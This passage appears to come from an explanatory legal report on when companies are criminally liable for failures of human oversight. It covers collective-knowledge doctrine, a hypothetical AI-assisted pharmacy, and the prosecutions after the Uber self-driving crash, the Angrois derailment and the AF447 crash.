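Critics of collective knowledge worry that it can make a firm criminally liable for an accidental failure of communication. Elliott gives the example of an employee at a tax firm who submits a return without knowing it contains false information. A colleague knows, but is off sick that day. If a court adds their knowledge together, it would treat the firm as having knowingly submitted a false return.

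The lawyers Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in 1997 that courts had never really accepted such a broad doctrine, which Elliott reports they called "a frightening bedtime story". In their reading, Bank of New England and the earlier cases all involved wilful blindness, where someone strongly suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it. The evidence about the bank partly supports this reading, since employees had strong suspicions and did not ask. Their reading would also protect the tax firm, because nobody there was avoiding the truth.

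Elliott objects that wilful blindness makes little sense for a company as a whole. The employees already have the information and have merely failed to put it together, so the company would have to both know the truth and be avoiding it. This is less of a paradox if one person keeps others ignorant, as when an executive forbids engineers to send error rates to the compliance department. Solow thinks prosecutors could convict a company on the basis of such an act, but Diamantis doubts that the usual law of wilful blindness would apply, because the executive has kept other people ignorant and not necessarily herself. Even if Solow is right, his argument would not help convict the pharmacy, because nobody there planned to keep information from others.

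Diamantis instead distinguishes knowledge from information. Someone who has just received $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has all the information needed to tell whether they have five dollars, but doesn't know until they add it up. Similarly, suppose that two tellers at different branches of a bank each pay the same customer $5,500, and a third employee knows that the bank must report totals above $10,000. Strictly, adding up their knowledge gives three separate facts. To say that the bank knows it must file a report, a court also has to credit it with a conclusion that nobody has drawn. Diamantis accuses courts of doing this without saying so, and without any limit on which conclusions count.

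He would set a limit based on effort and obviousness. Effort is what the company would have to put into running a system that put an employee in a position to draw the conclusion. Obviousness is the proportion of similar companies whose systems would lead to it. A company would count as knowing a conclusion only if reaching it took relatively little effort and a large majority of its peers would have done so. Without those high thresholds, the test would in effect measure whether the company had been reasonable, and it would punish negligence as if it were knowledge.

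This test suits AI deployers quite well. The pharmacy needed only to multiply the error rate by the number of prescriptions and divide the workload by two. But whether a conclusion is obvious depends on what competitors do. If almost no online pharmacy has compared its reviewers' workload with its promises, the conclusion is not obvious, and this shared bad practice could protect them all. Diamantis also concedes that his approach would require expert witnesses and make verdicts harder to predict. In an earlier article, *Corporate Criminal Minds* (Diamantis, 2016), he proposed that jurors simply infer a company's state of mind from its acts and circumstances, as they do with people.

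Elliott would look at how a company regulates itself instead of asking what it thinks. He borrows from management cybernetics, the study of how large organisations control their own behaviour. A thermostat can control a heater by responding only to whether a room is too hot or too cold. A company's rules and checks also have to filter out most of what happens, but sometimes they filter out information that the law requires the company to act on. In such cases, Elliott thinks judges should tell jurors to add up employees' knowledge, to show that the company had the information it needed but lacked an adequate system for using it.

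He would acquit the tax firm if its employee's failure to pass on the information went against both the firm's policies and its usual practice. The second condition matters for human oversight because a pharmacy could not defend itself with a manual that tells reviewers to read everything if they have never had time to do so.

The Bank of New England is a poor illustration of Elliott's theory, though, because its written rules were good enough but its staff did not follow them. Elliott says the rules were too crude to detect what McDonough was doing, but an internal memo of May 1983 required branch managers and head tellers to report multiple transactions that added up to more than $10,000 in a day, and the branch manual had a similar rule. A wider problem with his approach is that a company with an inadequate system has been careless but has not necessarily known anything. Elliott admits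 that broad theories of corporate knowledge stretch the wording of federal criminal laws. An offence of failing to maintain an adequate system would fit his argument better than one that requires knowledge.

### Does a company know what its software records?

The pharmacy's review software might record that reviewers spend 32 seconds on each prescription and almost never open the notes. In Bank of New England, the judge defined collective knowledge as the sum of what employees know. The software is not an employee, so its log adds nothing to that sum unless an employee reads it. The same would be true of a warning saved to a file, even if the software could detect that reviewers had stopped reading.

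The Supreme Court took a similar view of paper files in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The newspaper had printed an advertisement with errors, and its own files held news stories that contradicted it. The Court said the stories did not establish that the Times "knew" the advertisement was false, because the people responsible for publishing it had to have the required state of mind. The passage concerns documents, not facts that several employees remembered, so it is better evidence about logs than about the four employees, although Solow treats it as a rejection of collective knowledge in general. The ruling also concerned free speech in a civil case, so a criminal court need not apply it to a safety log.

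An unread log can still help convict a company. A manager who suspects reviewers are not reading what they review and cancels the weekly report to avoid finding out may be wilfully blind. Under the False Claims Act, a company that promises full human review but never looks at records that would show the review was incomplete might be acting in reckless disregard of the truth. For an offence of negligence, the log is evidence of how easily the company could have discovered the problem.

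Diamantis's test starts from what employees know, so it would not count everything in a database as known. But if an engineer knows the log exists and can get the average time per prescription with a single query, finding it takes very little effort. Diamantis expects automation and AI to make such checks easier, and companies would then count as knowing more.

If a company were treated as knowing everything in its records, it would have a reason to keep fewer logs, which are often the only evidence of whether a lapse was the reviewer's fault.

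### Laws that add up conduct

Australia and Canada have both passed laws that let courts combine the conduct of several people, but only for crimes of negligence.

Under section 12.4 of Australia's Criminal Code, a company can be negligent even if no employee was negligent enough to commit the offence. The court asks whether the company's conduct was negligent "when viewed as a whole", and it may add together the conduct of any number of employees, agents or officers. The combined conduct has to fall so far short of reasonable care, and involve so high a risk, that it merits criminal punishment.

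Prosecutors can also prove such negligence under the section with evidence such as inadequate management or supervision, or a failure to provide adequate systems for getting information to the people in the company who need it. The Bank of New England complained that it was unfair to convict it for poor communication. In Australia, a prosecutor can use poor communication as part of the case against a company, but must charge an offence of negligence and cannot treat the poor communication as knowledge.

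Section 12.3 attributes intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that expressly or tacitly authorised or permitted the offence. It does not add together the states of mind of different employees. A prosecutor can prove authorisation or permission through the board or a senior manager, or by showing that the company had a culture that encouraged or tolerated breaking the law, or failed to create one that required compliance. A practice of approving prescriptions unread might count as such a culture. Elliott worries that broad evidence about culture gives courts too little guidance, so he prefers to examine a company's systems.

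The Australian code applies to federal offences, and state law covers most killings, so the code would be more useful against a pharmacy that broke a federal rule than against one that caused a death without breaking one.

Canada changed its law after an explosion at the Westray coal mine killed 26 miners in 1992. Under section 22.1 of its Criminal Code, a prosecutor who charges an organisation with an offence of negligence must first prove that one of its representatives, who include employees and contractors, committed the offence, or that the combined conduct of two or more would have been the offence if one person had done it all. The prosecutor must then prove that the senior officer responsible for that part of the business, or the senior officers together, departed markedly from the care that could reasonably be expected to prevent the offence.

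A Canadian court could therefore ask whether one person who had cut the number of reviewers, given the rest more cases than they could handle, told nobody about the error rate and approved the fatal prescription would have been criminally negligent. The second step protects a company whose junior staff made an unlucky combination of mistakes that good managers could not have prevented. Section 22.1 could apply even if the patient had survived, because causing bodily harm by criminal negligence is also an offence in Canada. For crimes that require more than negligence, a separate section requires a senior officer with a guilty state of mind.

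### The Justice Department's change of policy

Federal prosecutors in the United States have become less interested in cases built on knowledge spread across employees. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that foreign bribery enforcement should focus on individual misconduct, not "collective knowledge theories". Under new guidelines for bribery cases, prosecutors were not to attribute "nonspecific malfeasance" to corporate structures.

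In December Galeotti and Todd Blanche, the Deputy Attorney General, said more generally that prosecutors should usually pursue a company only if they also had enough evidence to charge an individual whose conduct counted as the company's. Galeotti allowed for exceptions but stressed that the department did not want to hold companies liable for knowledge scattered among their staff.

In March 2026 Nyquist and colleagues thought the change might make little practical difference, since courts had already rejected most attempts to combine the intent of different employees. They also warned companies not to relax, because a later administration could reverse the policy while there was still time to prosecute, and the policy does not bind state prosecutors, such as those in Massachusetts. For now, though, it makes a federal prosecution unlikely when a company has designed an oversight role badly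 but no individual has committed a crime.

### The four employees under each rule

The table applies the rules to the pharmacy. The false promise would be a crime under American federal law only if the pharmacy made it both knowingly and wilfully. Causing the death would be an offence of negligence, and the last three rows apply only if the relevant country's law covers it.

| Rule | Accusation | Could the pharmacy be liable? |
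|---|---|---|
| One guilty employee (respondeat superior) | False promise | No. The compliance officer believed the promise, and the people who knew otherwise had not made it |
| Collective knowledge, as in Bank of New England | False promise | Possibly. The pharmacy knows all four facts, but the prosecutor still has to prove wilfulness, perhaps through flagrant indifference |
| PG&E trial instruction | False promise | No, because no particular employee was wilful |
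| D.C. Circuit's rule (civil) | False claims for payment | Only if it deliberately avoided the truth or recklessly disregarded it |
| Wilful blindness (Hagemann and Grinstein) | False promise | No, unless someone kept the facts apart on purpose |
| Effort and obviousness (Diamantis) | False promise | It probably knew, if most similar pharmacies compare workload with promises; wilfulness is a separate matter |
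| Inadequate systems (Elliott) | False promise | A judge could let the jury add up knowledge, because nobody had to tell compliance about staff cuts; wilfulness is a separate matter |
| Australia, section 12.4 | Death | Yes, if the combined conduct was bad enough |
| Canada, section 22.1 | Death | Yes, if the combined conduct was criminally negligent and senior officers fell markedly short |
| UK Corporate Manslaughter Act 2007 | Death | Yes, if there was a gross breach and senior management played a substantial part in it |

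If the operations manager had emailed the compliance officer about the staff cuts and the size of the queue, and the compliance officer had repeated the promise to the government anyway, one employee would have known that the promise was false. The pharmacy could then be guilty under respondeat superior without adding together what different employees knew. The email might also have saved the patient, if the compliance officer had then asked for more reviewers.

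## Who was blamed when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian?

A self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Uber had developed the driving system and was running the tests. The car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she spent much of the trip looking down. Uber had recently stopped sending a second person out in each car, and its driving system ran with the car's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off. Prosecutors cleared Uber and charged Vasquez, who eventually pleaded guilty to a lesser offence.

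### The last six seconds

The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road just before ten at night, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. She had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which may have affected her judgement. The car, a Volvo SUV, was approaching at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit.

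| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classes her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Classes her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Classes her as a vehicle travelling in the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classes her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
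| 1.2 | Classes her as a bicycle in the car's path, calculates that a collision is imminent, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

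Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression" and had added it because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. If the danger was real, the operator was supposed to take over, but the system gave no sound or light when the delay began, so the design depended on her having already seen the danger. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to make it less severe. The alert sounded when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

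### What the operator did

The car spent almost 39 minutes on public roads that evening and was moving for 31.5 of them. Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, or nearly 11 minutes. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came on an earlier lap, on the stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes.

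Records from a streaming service showed that Vasquez's account had been playing a television show continuously since before the car left the garage. Uber banned operators from using phones while operating a car, on penalty of dismissal. Vasquez told the NTSB that she had been using the car's tablet, which operators used to record unusual events, but its data showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes.

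An operator watching the road would probably have seen Herzberg in time. When the sensors first detected her, the car was still coming out of a curve, where drivers tend not to look beyond their own lane. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the road was straight and she was 243 feet ahead, under street lighting. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would likely have avoided the crash or reduced its force. Investigators who visited the road at the same hour could see considerably better than the car's own video suggested. Tempe's police chief had watched that video before saying, soon after the crash, that it would have been difficult for anyone to avoid hitting her.

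Vasquez's lawyers disputed the timing in a 2021 court filing, Kratter and Morrison's *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*. They subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from 3.9 seconds, which left 1.8 seconds for seeing Herzberg and reacting. This understates the time available, because a braking car covers less ground than one at full speed in the same time. At that speed, the Volvo could stop in a little over 70 feet, so the operator had about 170 feet, or 2.6 seconds, before she needed to brake.

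The lawyers had a better objection to the police evidence. A detective had told the grand jury that the crash "should have been easily avoided". According to the motion, he had assumed that Vasquez could see Herzberg from 143 feet and react in half a second. His notes included a second calculation, with a more realistic reaction time of 1.25 seconds, in which the car still hit Herzberg at 12 mph. The jurors never heard about it. The motion also argues that the detective should have used the NTSB's figure of 243 feet, but that would have weakened Vasquez's case, because even a driver who took 1.25 seconds to react would have stopped more than 90 feet short of Herzberg.

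### What the company did

When Vasquez began training in 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road, and the other took notes on a laptop about how the system was behaving. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It said a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person to do both jobs, and the change let it run more cars. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a safeguard, since the second person could also have spotted hazards and reminded the driver to pay attention. The remaining operator also sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

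Each car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Uber had 254 operators in Tempe and 16 supervisors. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the recordings showed 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had recently been rewarded for good performance.

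The Volvo came with its own system for detecting pedestrians and braking automatically, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are optimistic because the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in separate tests on a closed course, the standard car also either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

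Uber's self-driving division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations managed safety as an extra duty and had no experience in it. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and Uber trained its operators to be prepared for jaywalking pedestrians. The software did not account for them, so Uber relied on its operators to handle a danger it knew about.

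Uber resumed testing nine months later with two people in each car, Volvo's braking switched on, and a camera that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of its own radars. These changes suggest that the safeguards were practical, though improving precautions after an accident doesn't prove that a company was negligent before it.

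### Why "probable cause" does not mean guilt

The NTSB found that the "probable cause" of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators" and too few measures against complacency, all resulting from an "inadequate safety culture". It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors.

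The NTSB does not decide who is to blame, although this wording seems to put most of the blame on Vasquez. Its investigations have no opposing parties, and their purpose is to prevent accidents. Federal law prohibits people who sue for damages over an accident from using the NTSB's report as evidence. The phrase "probable cause" is also confusing because in criminal law it means enough evidence to charge someone.

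The NTSB addressed all six of the report's recommendations to organisations, including Uber, the state of Arizona and the federal road safety agency. This doesn't mean the NTSB thought Vasquez blameless, since a recommendation to one former operator would have prevented very little.

Kratter and Morrison misread the report in the opposite direction. They said that their client's conduct "barely cracked" the NTSB's top ten concerns, because it came ninth and tenth in a list of 19 findings. The list is not in order of importance, since it starts with things that played no part in the crash, such as the condition of the car.

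### How Uber was cleared

Tempe is in Maricopa County, whose prosecutors had a potential conflict of interest because they had partnered with Uber, according to ABC15's *Yavapai County Attorney clears Uber in deadly self-driving car crash in Tempe*. They passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of Yavapai County. In a letter to her Maricopa counterpart, Polk (2019) wrote that her office had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". This removed the conflict of interest, so she sent the case back for Maricopa County to consider other charges. She also recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen, because she doubted that the video was accurate.

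The letter gives no reasons for clearing Uber beyond "a very thorough review of all the evidence". It does not name the offences Polk considered or say whether she looked for crimes by individual managers. It also does not mention the second operator, the unwatched recordings or Volvo's brakes. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, warned against reading too much into the letter and said it "doesn't exonerate Uber", as Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*.

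Arizona's law on corporate crime, which resembles the Model Penal Code's narrow rule, may explain Polk's decision not to charge Uber. A prosecutor could have argued that senior managers recklessly tolerated phone use by hardly ever checking for it. But Uber had dismissed nine operators for using their phones, which makes toleration hard to prove. A charge based on a manager's own decision, such as removing the second operator, would have required proof that this one decision was grossly negligent. Polk may have reasoned this way, but she did not say so.

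Polk also made her decision more than eight months before the NTSB published its final report. By then the case had returned to the office that had stepped aside because of its ties to Uber. No prosecutor later charged the company or any of its managers.

### The case against Vasquez

A Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide on 27 August 2020, and she pleaded not guilty on 15 September, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Operator of self-driving Uber that struck, killed Tempe woman pleads not guilty*. The new County Attorney, Allister Adel, treated the case as one of distracted driving, which she called "an issue of great importance in our community", according to Phoenix New Times' *Uber Backup Driver Indicted in 2018 Self-Driving Crash That Killed Woman*.

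Vasquez's lawyers asked the court in 2021 to send the case back to the grand jury. Their main factual claim was that the police had confused her two phones, a work phone in a black case and a personal phone in a gold one. They said the camera showed her putting the black phone near her right knee, where she kept looking during the trip, and picking up the gold phone from the direction of the passenger seat after the crash. Only the gold phone had the streaming app. On this account, she was listening to the show, which Uber allowed, and looking down to read work messages on Slack, which Uber required operators to follow while driving.

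Some physical evidence supports this account, but it conflicts with what Vasquez told the NTSB. She said that her work phone was on the passenger seat, her personal phone was in her purse, and she was using the tablet just before the crash. The lawyers also had no record of her reading Slack messages, which they attributed to the limits of the software that police used to examine the phones. Kratter and Morrison (2022) acknowledged in a later letter to prosecutors, *Demand For Dismissal*, that the detective had described her smiling or laughing at times as she looked down. Either a funny message or a television show could explain that.

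The motion also describes a 48-minute call to the police from an Uber technical programme manager. He reportedly said that Uber had switched to single operators without an approved safety assessment, that some operators had fallen asleep in the cars, and that he had emailed his superiors about inattention two years before the crash. If his superiors read that email, it could help prove they were aware of the risk, as a charge of recklessness requires. But the defence team was summarising claims untested in court, and the caller accepted that Vasquez might share some of the blame. According to the motion, the detective who took the call apparently never wrote a report, so Polk may not have known about it when she cleared Uber.

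The grand jury did not hear about the call. The lawyers said it also heard nothing about the NTSB's findings, automation complacency or the removal of the second operator. Prosecutors replied that Vasquez could present her version at trial and that they were "not required to disclose every alternative theory of events". The judge refused to send the case back to the grand jury, as ABC15 reported. The jurors therefore charged Vasquez without hearing much of the evidence about how the company had designed her job.

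There was no trial because Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation. Arizona law defines endangerment as recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. It requires a more culpable state of mind than negligent homicide, but it is a less serious offence because the prosecution need not prove that the defendant caused a death. Because of the plea, the court did not have to decide how much Vasquez's conduct and Uber's each contributed to Herzberg's death. The plea also doesn't settle the dispute about the phones, since defendants often plead guilty to a lesser charge to avoid a worse result at trial.

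### A deliberate breach or a lapse Uber should have planned for?

The NTSB described Vasquez's conduct in two ways that seem to conflict. It called her 26.5-second look "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction" and her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Her lawyers relied on the second. They argued that prosecutors should have compared her with a reasonable person monitoring an automated car, not an ordinary driver, and that behaviour typical of such people cannot be a gross departure from reasonable care.

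They were right about the comparison, since monitoring a car is different from driving one. But typical behaviour isn't necessarily reasonable. Speeding is common too, and a jury can still find it grossly careless. The research on complacency also supports a narrower conclusion than the lawyers wanted. In the simulator experiments described earlier, people missed failures while doing other tasks the researchers had given them. That can excuse an operator who overlooks a pedestrian while recording a fault on the tablet. It is a much weaker excuse for one who chooses to watch television, although long hours with a reliable system may explain why doing so felt safe.

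Vasquez's guilt therefore depends more on what she was doing with her phones than on how many times she looked down. If she was watching the show, she broke a clear rule for her own entertainment, in a car that could kill someone. She also could not easily claim that a pedestrian in the road was unthinkable. Her lawyers said that she had never met a jaywalker on that route, but she and other operators had told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while operating test cars. If she was reading messages because Uber would otherwise reprimand her, the company had given her two jobs that nobody can do at the same time. She could still have kept her glances short, but much more of the blame would belong to whoever required her to read the messages.

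Uber's culpability depends less on the phones. If Vasquez was watching the show, she chose to, and Uber could not have known that she would do so that night. But Uber had 254 operators and had caught 18 using their phones despite making very few checks, so it could predict that some operators would. Uber trained operators for three weeks, banned phones and told operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel. These precautions worked only if operators followed them, but Uber rarely checked whether they did and had removed the person most likely to notice when they did not.

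Asking what would have saved Herzberg doesn't single out one culprit. Vasquez, the operator, probably would have saved her by paying attention, but the other possible safeguards didn't depend on Vasquez. Volvo's braking system probably would have saved Herzberg too. Uber's simulation of its own September 2018 software suggests that this version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. A second operator might also have seen her.

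In Britain, prosecutors could have considered charging Uber with corporate manslaughter without first identifying a guilty manager. The NTSB's investigation covered much of what a jury would have needed to consider, including the missing safety plan, the unwatched recordings and the decision to use one operator. The jury would still have had to find that these failings were gross by the standards of a company testing such cars in 2018, and that senior management played a substantial part in them.

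## Why did Spanish and French appeal courts reach opposite answers in 2026?

No court compared the Uber operator's fault with the company's. In 2026 two European appeal courts had to decide whether failing to prepare for human error was itself a crime. Both cases followed disasters in which the people at the controls had clearly made mistakes. On 23 January the Provincial Court of A Coruña, in north-western Spain, acquitted a railway safety director over a derailment at Angrois and upheld the driver's prison sentence of two and a half years. On 21 May the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France over the crash of flight AF447, whose pilots had mishandled a sensor failure.

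Neither case involved AI. The driver at Angrois was not overseeing an automated system, because the railway had switched off the one that might have stopped his train. The pilots of AF447 were closer to the overseers of an AI system, because they had been monitoring an autopilot that suddenly disconnected and left them to fly the aircraft.

### A phone call before the curve

On the evening of 24 July 2013, Francisco Garzón was driving a high-speed Alvia train towards Santiago de Compostela for Renfe, Spain's state rail operator. At Angrois, just before the city, the line bends and the speed limit drops to 80 km/h. Garzón's reference point for braking was a signal about 3.6 kilometres before the curve. A few seconds before he reached it, the train's warning system sounded, but only to indicate that the track ahead was clear. He was on the phone with the train's conductor, who had called about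 work, and he passed the signal at roughly 199 km/h without slowing down, which left him little more than a minute before the curve.

The driver braked too late, and the train derailed at 179 km/h, according to Spain in English's *Spanish train driver and safety director convicted over deadly 2013 crash* (2024). Most reports put the death toll at 80, though the criminal case covered 79 deaths.

The train also carried equipment for a more capable system, ERTMS, the European standard for train control. ERTMS supervises a train's speed continuously and brakes automatically if the train is going too fast. The older Spanish system, ASFA, warns drivers about braking points but does not supervise speed along the whole route. A witness told an inquiry in the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of Spain's parliament, that relying on ASFA left the driver as the only safety barrier at the curve.

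Renfe had stopped using ERTMS on this type of train in June 2012, because faults in the on-board equipment were causing unplanned stops and delays. Adif, the public body that manages the tracks, initially approved the change for a month, but ERTMS was still off 13 months later. *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial?* (Bustos, 2026) reports that nobody had assessed the specific risk at the curve. Engineers at Ineco, a public engineering company, had advised against running these trains without ERTMS.

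Several specialists thought ERTMS would have prevented the crash. Two of them, from the public research centre Cedex, said it would have stopped the train in time and that disconnecting it had multiplied the risk by a million. César Mariñas, an expert in the court case, said there would have been no accident if ERTMS had been live as far as kilometre 88. The curve is at kilometre 84, and the trackside equipment ended before it, so it is less certain that switching the system back on inside the train would have been enough.

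In July 2024 Judge Elena Fernández Currás convicted both Garzón and Andrés Cortabitarte, Adif's former director of traffic safety. She sentenced each to 30 months in prison and a 54-month ban from his profession, according to Railvolution's *Verdict reached on Angrois derailment* (2024). She held Garzón, the driver, guilty for letting the call distract him, and Cortabitarte guilty for not providing safeguards against a foreseeable human error (Reinero, 2026, *Víctimas de Angrois recurren al Constitucional la absolución del cargo de Adif*).

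### Why the safety director was acquitted

The Provincial Court overturned Cortabitarte's conviction on three grounds, which Bustos sets out.

The court held that no Spanish or European law clearly required a further risk study when the line opened in 2011. Cortabitarte had followed the normal procedure, and by the norms of the time the risk was acceptable to leave with the driver. Ara's *The former head of traffic safety at Adif has been acquitted* reports that the court thought he had met the established standards for opening new lines. As in the *Herald of Free Enterprise* trial, ordinary industry practice helped the defence. The court also in effect treated the driver's attention as an approved safety measure, although psychologists had known for decades that attention lapses.

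The court also found too little proof of causation. It required near-certainty that the missing study would have led Adif to provide ERTMS protection and that this would have prevented the driver's mistake from killing anyone. That is hard to prove for a decision taken long before an accident. The study would have had to identify the curve as dangerous, Adif would have had to respond with automatic braking, and the braking would have had to work that evening. If each step had a 90% chance, the chance of all three would be only about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Under this test, failing to carry out a study also makes the case harder to prove, because there is no record of what the study would have found.

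The third ground was that Cortabitarte's decisions had to be assessed by what people knew in 2011, without hindsight from the crash. That principle is sound, since any curve looks more dangerous after a train has derailed there. But the drop from about 200 km/h to 80 was part of the line's design, and people already knew before the crash that drivers sometimes get distracted.

On the day of the ruling, Bustos (2026), in *Court clears Adif ex-safety chief in Angrois crash*, reported that the court was unanimous. Three days later he reported a two-to-one majority, named the dissenting judge as Marta Canales Gantes and described her opinion in some detail. The later account is much more likely to be right.

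Canales Gantes thought Adif did have a duty to assess the risk before opening the line, under European standards from CENELEC, a body that writes technical standards for electrical equipment. She pointed out that Cortabitarte had signed the line's safety certificate on 7 December 2011 without verifying that the line met those standards, and that he had authorised the disconnection of ERTMS. In her view, skipping the assessment put the whole burden on the driver. Such standards do not normally bind anyone unless a law or contract adopts them, so her disagreement with the majority was partly about where a safety director's duties come from. If they come only from legislation, a manager can ignore the industry's best technical advice without breaching a duty.

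Ara's *Train accident* (2026), an interview with a lawyer for the victims, describes the ruling as placing all responsibility on the driver. That is true only of criminal responsibility, because Renfe and its insurer still face more than €22 million in compensation.

### The driver's pardon

The case began before a December 2015 reform widened access to Spain's Supreme Court, so neither side could bring an ordinary appeal. Garzón and some of the victims have instead gone to the Constitutional Court, which considers whether a ruling violated fundamental rights. One victim, a train driver who was travelling as a passenger, argues that Cortabitarte's acquittal denied him effective judicial protection.

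Garzón has also asked the government for a pardon. In September 2026 prosecutors supported a partial one, citing his lung disease, his care for his disabled mother and the extraordinarily long time since the crash, according to elDiario.es' *Fiscalía se muestra a favor de un indulto parcial al maquinista* (2026). None of these reasons concerns how Adif and Renfe had set up his job.

Fernández Currás, the judge who had convicted both men, also supported a pardon, according to esRadio's *La juez del accidente del Alvia informa a favor del indulto* (2026). She cited "reasons of justice and equity" and said that the driver would bear moral condemnation for life, whether or not he went to prison (El Español, *La jueza de Santiago, a favor de indultar al maquinista de Angrois*, 2026). RTVE's *La jueza informa a favor del indulto "parcial" al maquinista de Alvia* (2026) describes the pardon as partial.

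On 15 October a judge suspended Garzón's entry into prison until the government decides whether to pardon him (elDiario.es, *La jueza suspende la entrada a prisión del maquinista del Alvia*, 2026). A victims' association complained that after 13 years "nobody is responsible" (Pérez Vilar, *El maquinista de Angrois recibe «con tranquilidad» la suspensión de su entrada*, 2026). A pardon can reduce the driver's punishment, but it cannot shift any blame to the people who relied on him.

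### What the Paris court held against Airbus and Air France

Air France flight AF447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the Airbus A330 slowed until it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recovered control. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

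The pilots undoubtedly made errors, and the Cour d'appel de Paris had to decide why trained pilots had made them. Its summary, *Les fautes retenues*, lists four faults by Airbus and two by Air France.

| Company | What it did wrong | What the court thought would otherwise have been possible |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Its cockpit display gave no general message in the first seconds to explain where the failure came from | The crew could have reacted correctly |
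| Airbus | It had not yet introduced its stall recovery procedure | The crew could have saved the aircraft, which experts thought recoverable at 35,000 feet |
| Airbus | It kept rating the probe failure as "major" instead of "hazardous" | The European safety agency could have ordered changes to procedures and training, and the aircraft could have stayed on the ground |
| Airbus | It stayed silent or delayed when it should have informed airlines | Airlines could have warned and trained their crews sooner |
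| Air France | It gave pilots no suitable training for iced-up probes | The crew could have handled the failure |
| Air France | It dealt poorly with crews' reports of repeated icing incidents in 2008 and 2009 | Pilots could have learned from those incidents |

The court found that each of these failures was negligent and had contributed "indirectly but certainly" to the situation that made the deaths possible. All six occurred before the flight and affected what its pilots knew, saw or had practised when the probes froze.

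The severity rating determined whether anyone outside Airbus would have to act. With a higher rating, the decision would no longer have rested mainly with the manufacturer. Similarly, if the online pharmacy's managers recorded the blood-thinner errors as a minor software issue, the errors might not reach anyone with the power to delay the launch.

The finding about crew reports is the most useful for organisations that employ overseers. Crews had already experienced and reported the same failure, and the court blamed Air France for not turning their experience into guidance for other pilots. A company that asks its reviewers to report problems with an AI system, then does nothing with the reports, creates evidence that it could have foreseen the next failure.

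### Why pilot error did not break the chain

Airbus argued that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the crash and so broke the causal chain between its own conduct and the deaths. The court replied that the faults it had found ruled out this argument from the start, and that the case file did not support it either. If a company fails to prepare people for an emergency, it should expect them to react with confusion, so it would be odd if that reaction cleared the company.

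French law supports this approach, because another person's fault clears a defendant only if it was the sole cause of the harm, so pilot error could be one cause of the crash without excusing Airbus or Air France. The court went further and held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. That phrase is best read as a conclusion about legal responsibility, since the pilots clearly made errors in flying the aircraft.

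The companies can reasonably reply that the crews who reported icing incidents in 2008 and 2009 landed safely, so the failure was survivable with the training and displays of the time. The AF447 crew also did not respond effectively to a loud stall warning, so it is hard to be certain that another on-screen message would have saved them. Better training is more likely to have helped, because it might have changed how the pilots interpreted everything they saw and heard. The court did not have to find that each improvement would have been enough alone, but its claim that all six faults certainly contributed is open to doubt.

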